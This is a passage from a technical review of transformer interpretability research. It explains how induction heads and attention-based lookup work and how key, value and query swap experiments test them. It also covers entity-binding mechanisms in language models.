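| 2 | B | A | yes | B |
| 3 | C | B | no | C |
| 4 | A | C | no | A |

A single layer can't do this, because a token's key would then depend only on that token and its position, not on its neighbour.

The key and the value at position 2 come from the same vector but describe different tokens. A Hopfield network returns the same stored pattern that it matches to its state, so recall completes or repairs the starting state. An induction head instead links two different items, as when someone sees a face and recalls a name.

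Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, define an idealised induction head. Apart from a small penalty for distance, its output is

Σ_s softmax_s(x_L · x_{s−1} / σ) x_s

where x_L is the current token's vector, the sum runs over earlier positions s, and a small σ lets the best match dominate. This is the Hopfield update with one change: each weight comes from one token but applies to the next.

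Because of that offset, repeating the update moves the head through the text instead of letting it settle on a stored pattern. With B as the new query, for example, the head returns C. Something similar happens when a model generates text, because each token it produces becomes the next query.

Xu and colleagues also designed an attention layer with the offset built in. Each head learns four numbers that mix a token's key and value with those of the token before it:

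key at position i = α₁kᵢ + α₂kᵢ₋₁

value at position i = β₁vᵢ + β₂vᵢ₋₁

If α₂ and β₁ are 1 and the other two are 0, every position pairs the previous token's key with its own value. On random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, a one-layer model with this pairing learned induction perfectly, and faster than an ordinary two-layer model. An ordinary one-layer model struggled to learn it. The pairing gave no advantage when the models had to memorise about 200 fixed three-token sequences. It therefore helps a model use associations that appear in the context, but not those it has to store in its weights.

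Some models implement the circuit differently. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of an earlier head that attends from the second A to the first and copies the first A's position to the current token. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. In this version, the earlier head matches tokens by content, and the induction head finds B by position. The induction head's attention pattern looks the same in both versions, so it can't show which head matches by content.

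### Associations stored in the weights

The weights that carry out these steps can themselves be described as a memory. The outer product u vᵀ of two vectors is a matrix that turns v into a multiple of u and turns any vector perpendicular to v into zero. A sum of outer products can therefore store many pairs at once:

W = Σₜ uₜ vₜᵀ

If the vectors vₜ have length one and are all perpendicular, W turns each vₜ into exactly its partner uₜ. A model has far more tokens than dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular, and each result also contains small amounts of other tokens' partners.

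Let eₜ be the vector for token t, let pₜ be the vector that marks a position as preceded by t, and let uₜ be the direction in the residual stream that makes t more likely as the next token. The circuit needs three such matrices.

| Part of the circuit | Matrix | What it links |
|---|---|---|
| Output-value circuit of the previous-token head | Σₜ pₜeₜᵀ | a token with the mark it leaves on the next position |
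| Query-key circuit of the induction head | Σₜ eₜpₜᵀ | the current token with positions that it preceded earlier |
| Output-value circuit of the induction head | Σₜ uₜeₜᵀ | a token with the prediction of that token |

In the example, the state at B is e_B + p_A. If all the vectors have length one and are perpendicular to one another, the query e_A scores 1 against this state and 0 against the state at C, e_C + p_B.

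Each of these matrices links a token to another representation of the same token. The pair A and B comes from the text and is not stored in any of them. An induction head can therefore complete pairs of random tokens that never occurred together in training. A matrix containing the term u_B e_Aᵀ would instead store the pair and predict B after A in every text.

Bietti and colleagues analysed how a simplified model learns such associations. According to Xu and colleagues' summary of that work, the model first learns which tokens generally follow which, then acquires the memories for the induction head from the top down.

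The weights of small trained models fit this description. In a replication that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper, Redwood Research found that the previous-token head copies information into a new subspace and that the induction head's query-key matrix maps that information back to the usual token vectors.

### Matching scores and copying scores

In larger models the weights are harder to read, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on random tokens. Random tokens matter because in ordinary text a head could attend to a plausible next word without having matched anything. The prefix-matching score, measured on 25 random tokens repeated four times, is the average share of attention a head gives to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. The copying score measures how much the head raises the probability of the token it attends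 to, compared with the other tokens in the sequence, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The matching and copying scores correspond to separate parts of lookup, finding an item and returning it. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high matching scores but negative copying scores. These heads attend to the token that followed the current token earlier in the context, and make the model less likely to predict it next.

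*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) computed both scores for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and counted the seven heads above the 95th percentile on both as induction heads. About 51 heads exceed each threshold by definition, so two or three would exceed both if the scores were unrelated. The scores are therefore related, but most of the heads that match most strongly don't strongly promote the matched token.

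The model may have more or fewer than seven induction heads, however. A percentile threshold selects the same number of heads whether many of them match well or hardly any do. The copying score also counts only a head's direct effect on the prediction, so it misses heads that affect the prediction only through later layers.

Chen and colleagues had found ten heads that carry a user's stated opinion to the end of the prompt, and they ran this test to see whether these were induction heads. None of the ten met both criteria. Eight were still among the ten most important heads when the user described an answer without using any of its words, so heads can pass on information from earlier in a prompt without copying a matched token.

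### Evidence that models use induction heads

Olsson and colleagues linked induction heads to in-context learning, which they measured as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this advantage grew abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and induction heads appeared during the same part of training. An advantage of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th token, as a geometric average. One-layer models didn't develop induction heads and gained little of the advantage.

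The models' errors changed at the same time. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, they became better at completing repeated names such as "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" twice before. One would expect a lookup to make this mistake, because it returns the word that followed "Mrs" earlier, whether or not that word fits the new sentence.

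The shared timing might instead arise because models learn at that point to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other useful circuits. For the larger models, Olsson and colleagues also had only 14 or 15 snapshots from all of training, so two changes could seem simultaneous when they weren't.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports an experiment that changed the architecture so that each head's key could mix the current token's key with the previous one's. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier. The change supplies what the previous-token head contributes to the induction circuit, so the result is better evidence that induction heads produce in-context learning than the fact that both appear at the same point in training.

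Ablations gave the strongest evidence, but only for small models. In models without feed-forward layers, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues kept every attention pattern fixed when they removed a head, so these results measure what a head returns, not how it helps later heads find a match. They considered the evidence only suggestive for small models with feed-forward layers, and they had no ablations for their full-scale models.

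Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, tested eight small public models and found in each a head with a matching score between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. Zeroing the highest-scoring head reduced copying significantly more than zeroing random heads in only three of the eight models. The effect was weak or absent in the GPT-2 models. GPT-2 small has several induction heads, so the others may compensate when one is zeroed.

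Removing the feed-forward block in the same layer lowered the copying measure at least as much as removing the head. In Pythia-70M, removing the block lowered it by 2.16, and removing the head lowered it by 1.41. But a whole block is a much larger part of the network than one head, and removing it gives later layers unfamiliar inputs. Attention-only models learn induction without feed-forward blocks, so the lookup itself doesn't require one.

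Redwood Research tested the lookup account more directly by replacing attention patterns in two-layer attention-only models with ideal ones. Removing a head raises the loss, and they measured how much of that increase the ideal pattern prevented. A perfect previous-token pattern preserved 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, a pattern that attended only to the first token and to exact one-token matches preserved about 65%, and adding two-token matches preserved another 10%. Exact lookup, with attention going to the first token when nothing matches, thus explains about three quarters of the induction head's contribution in these models.

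In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated how much each training text had contributed to the induction heads of four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. The most influential texts were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX code and meaningless strings. Duplicating these texts made induction heads appear sooner and removing them made the heads appear later, while the same changes to randomly chosen texts had little effect. The models ended up with similar matching scores either way, so the selected texts affected the speed of learning more than the final result.

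In-context learning, measured much as Olsson and colleagues measured it, rose and fell with the matching scores. But repetitive texts could also train other parts of a model to exploit repetition, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the heads as an ablation does.

### Longer matches and conflicting cues

An induction head attends more strongly to longer matches, as in Oskin's census of Mistral-7B, whereas a lookup table returns an entry if the key matches and nothing if it doesn't.

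Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small attention-only diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens and can see the text on both sides of a gap. For the first step of induction, these models develop one head that copies the previous token's identity and another that copies the next token's. Later heads use both to find where the same neighbours occurred before.

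Catruna and Radoi measured how much an earlier copy of a passage raised the log-probability of the correct token at a gap in that passage. The increase depended on how many of the gap's neighbouring tokens matched the copy.

| Matching neighbours | Gain in nats | Approximate factor by which the correct token's probability rose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 1 |
| One on each side | 2.28 | 10 |
| Two on each side | 4.29 | 73 |

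Longer matches added almost nothing. Catruna and Radoi explain the jump from one neighbour to two on each side by sharper attention to the matching place, which the softmax would produce. Suppose each matching neighbour adds 4 to a key's score and the other 511 keys score 0. One match gives the key about 10% of the attention weight, and two give it 85%.

The models also received conflicting cues. For a gap between X and Y, one earlier passage matched only X, on the left, and supported answer A, while another matched only Y, on the right, and supported answer B. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Removing the head that copies the previous token shifted the prediction towards B, and removing the head that copies the next token shifted it towards A.

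This is strong evidence for matching by content, because damaging part of the key changed the prediction in the direction that content matching implies. It also shows that when two entries match equally well, the circuit doesn't lead the model to favor either one. The experiments used random tokens and models with two or three layers, so heads in large models may combine cues differently.

### Matching by meaning

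Some heads that copy random tokens also match different words with the same meaning. In their 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that, when a sentence appeared first in English and then in French or German, attended to the earlier word whose translation came next. Its matching score on random tokens was 0.85, but its copying score was only 0.20. They suggested that later layers have to process the head's output before it affects the prediction.

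Another head in the same model matched categories. The prompt contained lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At each colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category, compared with about 25% for a head that spread its attention evenly over the earlier lines. The head often skipped lines that shared a word with the current one but belonged to a different category.

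A head's ability to match different words can come from earlier layers. If those layers give "temple" and "Tempel" similar vectors, the circuit that matches identical tokens will match these two as well. Olsson and colleagues selected these heads as examples, so the heads are evidence that such matching occurs, but not of how common it is.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, use "semantic induction head" for a head that attends to one item in a relation and promotes the other. For example, when it attends to "pen", it raises the probability of "writing", because a pen is used for writing. An ordinary induction head instead promotes the token it attends to.

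Ren and colleagues computed a relation index for each of the 384 heads of InternLM2-1.8B. In cases where a head attended mainly to the first item of a related pair, the index measured what share of the head's total boost to earlier tokens went to the related item. For each of seven relations, such as "part of" and "used for", between 5 and 15 heads scored notably high. These heads developed at about the same stage of training as the model's ability to find patterns in a prompt.

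The index is weaker evidence of lookup than the scores on random tokens. Ren and colleagues replaced the items with capital letters so that each item was a single token. A head that promoted all the other letters equally would then also get a high index, about a quarter in a sentence with four other letters. Comparing the related letter with unrelated letters in the same sentence would show whether a head had picked out the relation.

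### Induction heads and few-shot learning

Researchers have often credited induction heads with few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from a few examples in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares these heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head carries a summary of the task, such as giving a word's opposite.

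To find function-vector heads, they gave the models prompts whose examples had shuffled answers. They then replaced one head's output with its average over correct prompts for the same task and measured how much this helped the model answer correctly. To find induction heads, they used a matching score on repeated random tokens. They took the top 2% of heads on each measure. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. But heads in one group typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other group's measure.

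This correlation strongly affected the ablation results. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest matching scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. But when they left the top function-vector heads in place, the drop was about the same as for random removal in models with more than 1 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still greatly reduced accuracy.

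The results differed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, which is how much better a model predicts later tokens than earlier ones. In models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this advantage more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference was smaller in larger models. Olsson's group and Yin and Steinhardt reached different conclusions largely because they defined in-context learning differently.

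The function-vector score is also unsuited to detecting lookup, because averaging over many prompts keeps only what a head contributes to every prompt of a task. An induction head's output depends on which token it has found, so most of it would disappear in the average.

Exact lookup is also often of little use in few-shot tasks. If the examples are "hot, cold" and "big, small" and the last item is "early", the prompt doesn't contain the answer "late". A head can copy the comma or the format, but the answer has to come from the weights. The weak effect of removing induction heads on such tasks is therefore poor evidence about whether those heads retrieve tokens that are in the prompt.

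A head's role can also change during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had high matching scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. They saw no head change in the other direction. Some heads classed as carrying a task summary in the finished model may therefore have begun as lookup heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn.

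## Swapping keys and values to test for lookup

A head's attention weights show where it reads, but not how reading there affects the model's answer. Suppose a head puts 90% of its weight on the word "red" just before the model answers "red". The head may have found the word by matching the question, or it may always read three tokens back. The answer may also come from a different head, if this one's value vector at "red" is short or holds nothing about colour. Key swaps and value swaps together can distinguish these cases.

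### Predictions for two pairs

Suppose a prompt lists "Ana red, Ben blue" and then asks for Ana's colour. As in an induction head, the key at each colour encodes the name before it, and the value encodes the colour. A second prompt lists the same pairs in the opposite order, "Ben blue, Ana red". An experimenter can replace the keys, the values, or both at the two colour positions in the first prompt with those from the same positions in the second. The table gives predictions for a head that looks up the name and for one that always reads the first colour.

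| Edit | Lookup head reads | Lookup head returns | Positional head reads | Positional head returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | position 1 | red | position 1 | red |
| Swap the keys | position 2 | blue | position 1 | red |
| Swap the values | position 1 | blue | position 1 | blue |
| Swap both | position 2 | red | position 1 | blue |
| Ask about Ben | position 2 | blue | position 1 | red |

A value swap has the same effect on both heads, so it shows that a head returns the value stored at the position it attends to, but not what determines where it attends. Only an edit to the keys or the query can show that.

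The test has to measure attention weights as well as the output, because a key swap and a value swap produce the same output and differ only in where the head attends. If the lookup head gives the matching colour a weight of α and the other colour 1 − α, its output after either swap is (1 − α) red + α blue.

Replacement vectors from a second prompt change the content at each position without changing the position. Exchanging vectors within a single prompt is simpler but is a poor test. If each key keeps its value, the output stays the same in every head, even one with random weights, because softmax attention doesn't depend on the order of the key-value pairs. If only the keys are exchanged, any position information they contain moves with them, and a positional head's attention would follow it.

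### Running the test

The two prompts must have the same length, with corresponding tokens at the same positions. The experimenter runs the model on both, caches the queries, keys and values of one or more heads, and reruns the first prompt with some of them replaced by those from the second. The attention weights then show whether the query matches a key at a different position, the head's output shows what it returned, and the probabilities of the possible answers show whether the rest of the model used that output.

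Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, ran a version of this test on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. Each image was a row of four panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and the question asked for the letter inside a named shape. The two runs used the same shapes in different orders, with different letters and questions. The researchers kept only pairs of runs in which each kind of information an edit could transfer would lead to a different letter. They ranked all 1,152 heads on 200 pairs, used another 100 to choose how many heads to edit, and reported results on 500 more, since without fresh pairs some heads would look important by chance.

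One control uses random heads from the same layers, and others use different donor prompts. Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, copied a line's keys and values back into the prompt they came from and confirmed that the results didn't change. They also used donors in which every value was different. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes a donor that follows the same rule but contains different random tokens. Any effect that persists with this donor can't depend on which tokens the donor contained.

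The swap must also reach the token where the matching happens, which may not be the last one. Oskin hid a code in a long document with three similar codes and controlled the position at which the right passage became visible to Mistral-7B. The model answered correctly in 75 of 81 cases when the passage became visible one position before the question's key word, and in none when it became visible one position after. A swap applied only at the end of such a question could miss the lookup.

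### Position, shared keys and unnatural vectors

Many models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys, but not values, by angles that depend on their positions. A key copied from position 50 to position 900 would still have the rotation for position 50. Matched prompts avoid this problem. Otherwise, the experimenter has to rotate the key by the difference between the two positions' rotations, which gives the same key as if it had been rotated only for position 900.

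To save memory, several query heads often share one set of keys and values. In Qwen3-VL-8B four heads share each set, so changing a stored key would change what all four match. Gandikota and colleagues instead recomputed the scores for one head at a time. For values, they changed the head's output from o to

o + Σₛ αₛ (vₛ′ − vₛ)

where αₛ is the head's weight on token s, vₛ is the original value and vₛ′ is the replacement. Replacing a head's whole output, as *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* does, also avoids the sharing problem, but can't separate keys from values.

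A further difficulty is that a token's value can contain more than the token. Oskin placed every distant token of a document at the same position and asked Mistral-7B about the order of two distant mentions. The model answered 75% of 40 questions correctly, well above chance, so earlier layers must have written the order into the keys and values. In the two-pair example, the value at "blue" might likewise encode "second in the list". A donor that changes the colour but keeps the order would control for this.

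Mixing vectors from two runs can also produce combinations that never occur in normal use. *CacheLink* (2026) converts one model's stored keys and values for use by another. Replacing only the converted keys, or only the converted values, with the receiving model's own didn't consistently improve results across five tasks, because the effects of the keys and values depended on each other.

Vectors from a real run seem much safer to swap in than constructed ones. Oskin built artificial keys with a cosine similarity of 0.94 to the real ones, and the models found none of 16 hidden codes. When Mistral-7B processed each hidden passage without the preceding text, its keys had a similarity of only 0.84, but the model found all 16. A failed swap with constructed vectors is therefore weak evidence against lookup.

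### Name-mover heads and self-repair

In the classic study of heads that copy a name from the prompt, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) edited those heads' queries but not their keys or values. They prompted GPT-2 small with sentences that mention Mary and John and then break off at "John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Three "name-mover" heads attended to "Mary" and raised its probability. To test whether these heads copy, they multiplied a name's early residual vector by each head's output-value circuit. The same name was among the top five predictions in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

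Wang and colleagues then replaced the contribution that four earlier heads make to the name movers' queries with the contribution from sentences with unrelated names. The name movers' attention shifted from "Mary" towards "John". Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, caused a similar switch by scaling a single component of one earlier head's output. This switch depended on which name came first in the sentence, so the query can specify a place in a list instead of a name. Wang and colleagues didn't examine the keys, because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that they expected its key to hold little information about the task.

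Their best-known result concerns ablation. When they removed all the name movers at once, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied this compensation on ordinary text in models with up to 7 billion parameters. They define a head's direct effect as the amount its output adds to the score, or logit, of the correct next token, and measure

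self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and replacing its output with its output on unrelated text lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is about 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many heads in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

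Part of this compensation, possibly 30%, happens without any other head or feed-forward layer changing its output. Before making a prediction, the model divides the residual vector by a measure of the vector's size. Removing a head that pushes in the same direction as the rest of the network usually makes the vector smaller, so the division scales up what remains. For example, if the correct token's logit is 10 and the removed head supplied 0.5 of it, 9.5 remains. If the smaller divisor raises that by 2%, the final logit is 9.69, and the apparent loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5.

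Ablation therefore tends to understate what a head does. Self-repair can also weaken the effect of a swap, but if the head does lookup, the swap should produce a particular wrong answer. Backup heads that read the original prompt might restore "red", but they would not be expected to produce "blue". Getting "blue" is strong evidence of lookup, but a failed swap doesn't rule lookup out, because other heads may have outweighed the edited one.

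### Blocking the keys a head is said to read

Blocking a head's access to particular tokens is a simpler intervention than a swap. *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) did this with Qwen3-14B on a task where the model assigned diagnosis codes to hospital records from a list of 5,651 codes in the prompt. One head was active when the model wrote a code similar to one it had named earlier, such as N18.9 after N18.1. At the character where the two codes differ, the head put 33% of its attention on the earlier code.

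At that character, Saha Roy blocked the head from attending to the earlier code and compared the damage with that from ablating the head, measuring damage as the drop in the model's preference for the character it had written over the alternatives. Where the head mattered, blocking removed all of its effect in the median case, while blocking the same number of tokens in mentions of other codes removed none.

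Two other heads gave 45% and 47% of their attention to the lines of the code list that began with the letter the model was about to write. Blocking these lines removed 70% of the first head's effect but only 33% of the second's. The first head therefore depended on the lines more than the second did, even though the two attended to them almost equally.

The softmax redistributes blocked attention weight among the remaining tokens, so a blocked head still returns information from them. For the head that attends to similar codes, blocking lowered the model's preference by 0.44 nats on average, while ablating the head lowered it by 0.27. Blocking probably had the larger effect because the head returned misleading information from the other tokens.

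Blocking also does not show that the head recognises the earlier code. Saha Roy replaced that code in the text with a filler, an unrelated code or a code from the same chapter of the list. The model's preference fell by an average of 1.02, 1.14 and 1.04 nats respectively, with no detectable difference between the replacements. Saha Roy concludes that the head acts through the earlier mention, but that a general disruption of the text could explain these drops. A key swap would be a more specific test, because it could change what the head matches without changing the text for the rest of the model.

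### Editing queries, keys and values separately

Very few published studies replace only the keys or only the values and predict the answer that should result. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) replaces both together. *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026) replaces attention weights and values independently, which separates finding a match from returning its content but doesn't separate the key's effect from the query's. The experiments that turned image tokens into sinks edited only the keys, but they tested where attention went, not whether a match returned the right content.

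Wu and Shomali also moved keys and values together. A prompt set a = 14, b = 18, c = 20 and d = 11, and then stated a = b + 1, making a equal to 19. They replaced the stored keys and values of the last line with those from a prompt that stated a = c + 1. Llama-3.1-8B then answered 21 in 64.2% of cases, compared with 0.8% without the edit. When they hid the line c = 20, the model no longer gave that answer. The transplanted line had directed a later read to c but had not supplied the number itself, much as asking about Ben directs the lookup head to the other pair.

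The experiment by Gandikota and colleagues is the closest to the two-pair design. They found two groups of heads that do different parts of the lookup. "Binding heads" act at the word that names the shape, and "gaze heads" act at the colon just before the answer. The table shows the most common result when each group used vectors from the other run. The keys and values come from the image tokens.

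| Heads | Vectors replaced | Most common result | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | queries | the letter in the shape that the other question named | 81.0% |
| Binding | keys | the letter in the panel where the other image had the requested shape | 83.1% |
| Binding | queries and keys | the letter in the panel that answered the other question | 95.0% |
| Binding | values | no change | 95.4% |
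| Gaze | queries | the letter in the panel that answered the other question | 74.0% |
| Gaze | keys | no change | 93.2% |
| Gaze | values | the other image's letter from the same panel | 93.7% |

In the first six rows, the letter still came from the original image. The binding heads match by content, since changing which shape each panel's keys describe changes the panel they select. They return the panel's location, not its letter, so replacing their values has almost no effect. The gaze heads use that location as a query and return the letter. Rearranging the shapes in their keys hardly matters, so they match by place. The model as a whole performs an associative lookup, but neither group does it alone. Editing only the gaze heads would have suggested that the model retrieves by address.

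This experiment also measured how well attention identifies the heads whose content the model uses. The 32 gaze heads were chosen by the effect of replacing their queries. Giving them the other image's values changed the answer in 93.7% of cases, compared with only 64.8% for the 32 heads that attended most to the correct panel.

Gandikota and colleagues repeated the tests on four sizes of the model, identifying the heads separately in each. Key replacement and blocking would lead to opposite conclusions about how the binding heads' importance changes with model size.

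| Parameters | Answers that followed the replaced keys | Correct answers left after blocking the binding heads' view of the image |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 71.0% | 12.0% |
| 4 billion | 82.0% | 57.5% |
| 8 billion | 83.1% | 84.9% |
| 32 billion | 94.0% | 100.0% |

Replacing these heads' keys redirects the answer in both the smallest and largest models, even though blocking alone makes the heads appear essential in the smallest and irrelevant in the largest. The larger models evidently have other routes to the answer. In the 8-billion-parameter model, blocking the gaze heads' attention to the image left 88.2% of answers correct, because tokens between the shape word and the colon had also retrieved the letter. Blocking both routes left 2.6% correct.

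These are artificial images, and a text model may use keys and values differently. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports one of the few comparable tests on text, in a study of how a model combines the pieces of a split word. Three heads in an early layer carried much of the information from the word's first piece. Replacing the values at that position accounted for almost all of the attention effect, while replacing queries, keys or attention patterns changed almost nothing. This would happen if the heads read from a fixed position, but also if the keys in the two runs matched the query equally well. Replacing keys is therefore a fair test of lookup only when the new keys should change where the heads attend.

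### Moving keys and damaging values in a stored context

Oskin edited the stored context of Mistral-7B by changing the positions of keys while keeping their content, which complements the key swap. A document contained a seven-digit code paired with a word, and the question named the word. Oskin changed the stored positions in 25 ways, one of which put every distant key at the same position, and the model returned the correct code in all 7,500 trials. The model had trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. It still succeeded 96% of the time when Oskin moved the code's keys to position 60,000, but only 21% of the time at position 100,000.

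Within the trained range, the model doesn't need a distant key's exact position to find it. Rotary encoding rotates 64 pairs of dimensions in each key. Some pairs complete a turn every few tokens, while others take millions of tokens. The 15 slowest pairs, 23% of the total, supplied 59% of the score between a query and a distant key. When Oskin kept only the 22 slowest pairs, the model still picked the right code from among three in all 16 documents. With only the 15 slowest, it picked the right code in 14 of the 16.

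To test the values, Oskin left the keys intact in an 8,000-token document and changed what distant tokens returned.

| Values of distant tokens | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Replaced with a code for the token's identity | 0.44 |
| Set to zero | 0.82 |
| Replaced with identity codes assigned to the wrong tokens | 2.8 to 3.1 |

A wrong value did more than three times as much damage as no value. This can't be mainly because the codes are artificial, since the same kind of code did less damage than zeros when it belonged to the right token. The model evidently uses the content that comes back from distant tokens, which is consistent with what we would expect from a value swap.

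However, the edits applied to every head at once, and the outcome was a rise in loss over the whole document instead of a particular wrong answer. They don't show which heads read the values. A direct test would swap the real values of two hidden codes in selected heads and check whether the model then gives the other code.

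## Whether models find linked items by content or by position

To answer "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a language model has to keep track of which name goes with which food. Researchers call this entity binding, and it is a demanding test of content-based lookup because simpler strategies fail. The pairing exists only in the prompt, so the model can't recall it from its weights. A head that attends to names in general would match Pete and Ann equally well. An induction head returns what followed the earlier "pie", but the answer, "Ann", comes before it.

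A correct answer doesn't show how the model found "Ann". It may have searched for the name linked with "pie", or it may have worked out that "pie" is in the second clause and then read the name from that clause.

### Binding tags and lookbacks

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied prompts that say, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and then ask which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model marks each person and that person's country with matching tags, which they call binding IDs. The vector at the k-th country would then be the sum of a part for the country and a part for tag k. To say where Bob lives, the model would find the country whose tag matches Bob's.

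They estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 samples, then used it to swap the tags in LLaMA-30B. The table gives the model's accuracy, scored against the original pairs.

| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
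| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 0.97 to 0.98 | 1.00 |

Exchanging one set of tags reversed the answers, and exchanging both sets restored them, as expected if the model matches tags. Tags also transferred between some tasks. With three pairs, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33, tags from a task about fruits gave 0.80 on the capitals task, compared with 0.88 for the capitals task's own tags. But tags from a task about short biographies gave only 0.47, and one question-answering task involved a different mechanism.

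Feng and Steinhardt also moved the position signals of the two people, or of the two countries, past each other. The answers hardly changed, so the model wasn't matching token positions when it answered. The tags could still mean "first" and "second", because the model assigns them as it reads the text. When two tags were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%. They speculated that certain attention heads compare the tags, since a dot product can measure how similar they are.

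Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, described how a model could use such tags in a process they call a lookback. The model copies reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside the stored content, and the other, the pointer, sits at the later token where the model will use that content. The query formed from the pointer matches the key formed from the address, so the head retrieves the content. In an induction circuit, by contrast, the query comes from the repeated token itself.

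Prakash and colleagues tested this on stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one example for Llama-3-70B, the correct answer was "coffee", the second drink. A donor story reversed the order of the characters and used new drinks, so its correct answer was "tea", the first drink. The researchers replaced the last token's residual vector in the original story with the donor's. Replacing it between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", the first drink in the original story. Replacing it after layer 56 made the model answer "tea".

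The vector therefore contained something like "the first drink" until the model fetched the word itself. If it had contained the character's name, the answer would have stayed "coffee". The stories had only two characters, so they couldn't show how well this method works in a longer list.

### Three ways to point to an answer

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, extended the test to lists of up to 20 linked groups. They distinguish three kinds of information that the last token might use to find the answer:

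- In the positional mechanism, it holds the group's place in the list, such as "second".
- In the lexical mechanism, it holds the word that the question asks about, and the model returns the item linked with that word.
- In the reflexive mechanism, it holds a pointer to the answer's own token, which works only if that token is in the prompt.

All three lead to the same answer on an ordinary prompt, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of prompts to separate them. In the original prompt of one pair, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, in that order, and the question is what Tim loves. In the donor prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They took the last token's residual vector from the donor run, at the point just before the model retrieves its answer, and put it in the original run.

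| Information the model uses | What the donor's vector contains | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second group | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None from the donor | nothing that affects the answer | tea |

The experiments covered nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine were tested on two tasks, and two of them on all ten. When the list had 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2 2B's answers. Many of the answers that fitted none of the three mechanisms came from groups close to the one the positional mechanism pointed to, so this mechanism seems to give only an approximate position in the middle of a list.

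Longer lists also contain more text, which could have caused the blur. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore padded shorter lists with filler sentences to match the length of the 20-group list. The results changed little, so the number of groups matters more than the number of tokens.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports a similar blurring between nearby boxes in Gemma models. When the text said that an object was removed from one box, the model also became less likely to name objects in nearby boxes. This effect was much weaker when the prompt included two worked examples, so it may depend on how researchers set up the task.

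### Why the answer's place in its group matters

Where position was unreliable, the model relied mostly on the lexical mechanism when the answer was the last item in its group, and mostly on the reflexive mechanism when it was the first. When the answer was in the middle of a three-item group, the model used both.

The causal mask explains this difference. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "tea" can include information about "Tim", because "Tim" comes earlier. A query for "Tim" can therefore match the key at "tea" and return the answer to "What does Tim love?" But the vector at "Tim" can't include information about "tea", which comes later, so when the question is "Who loves tea?", no key at "Tim" can match a query for "tea".

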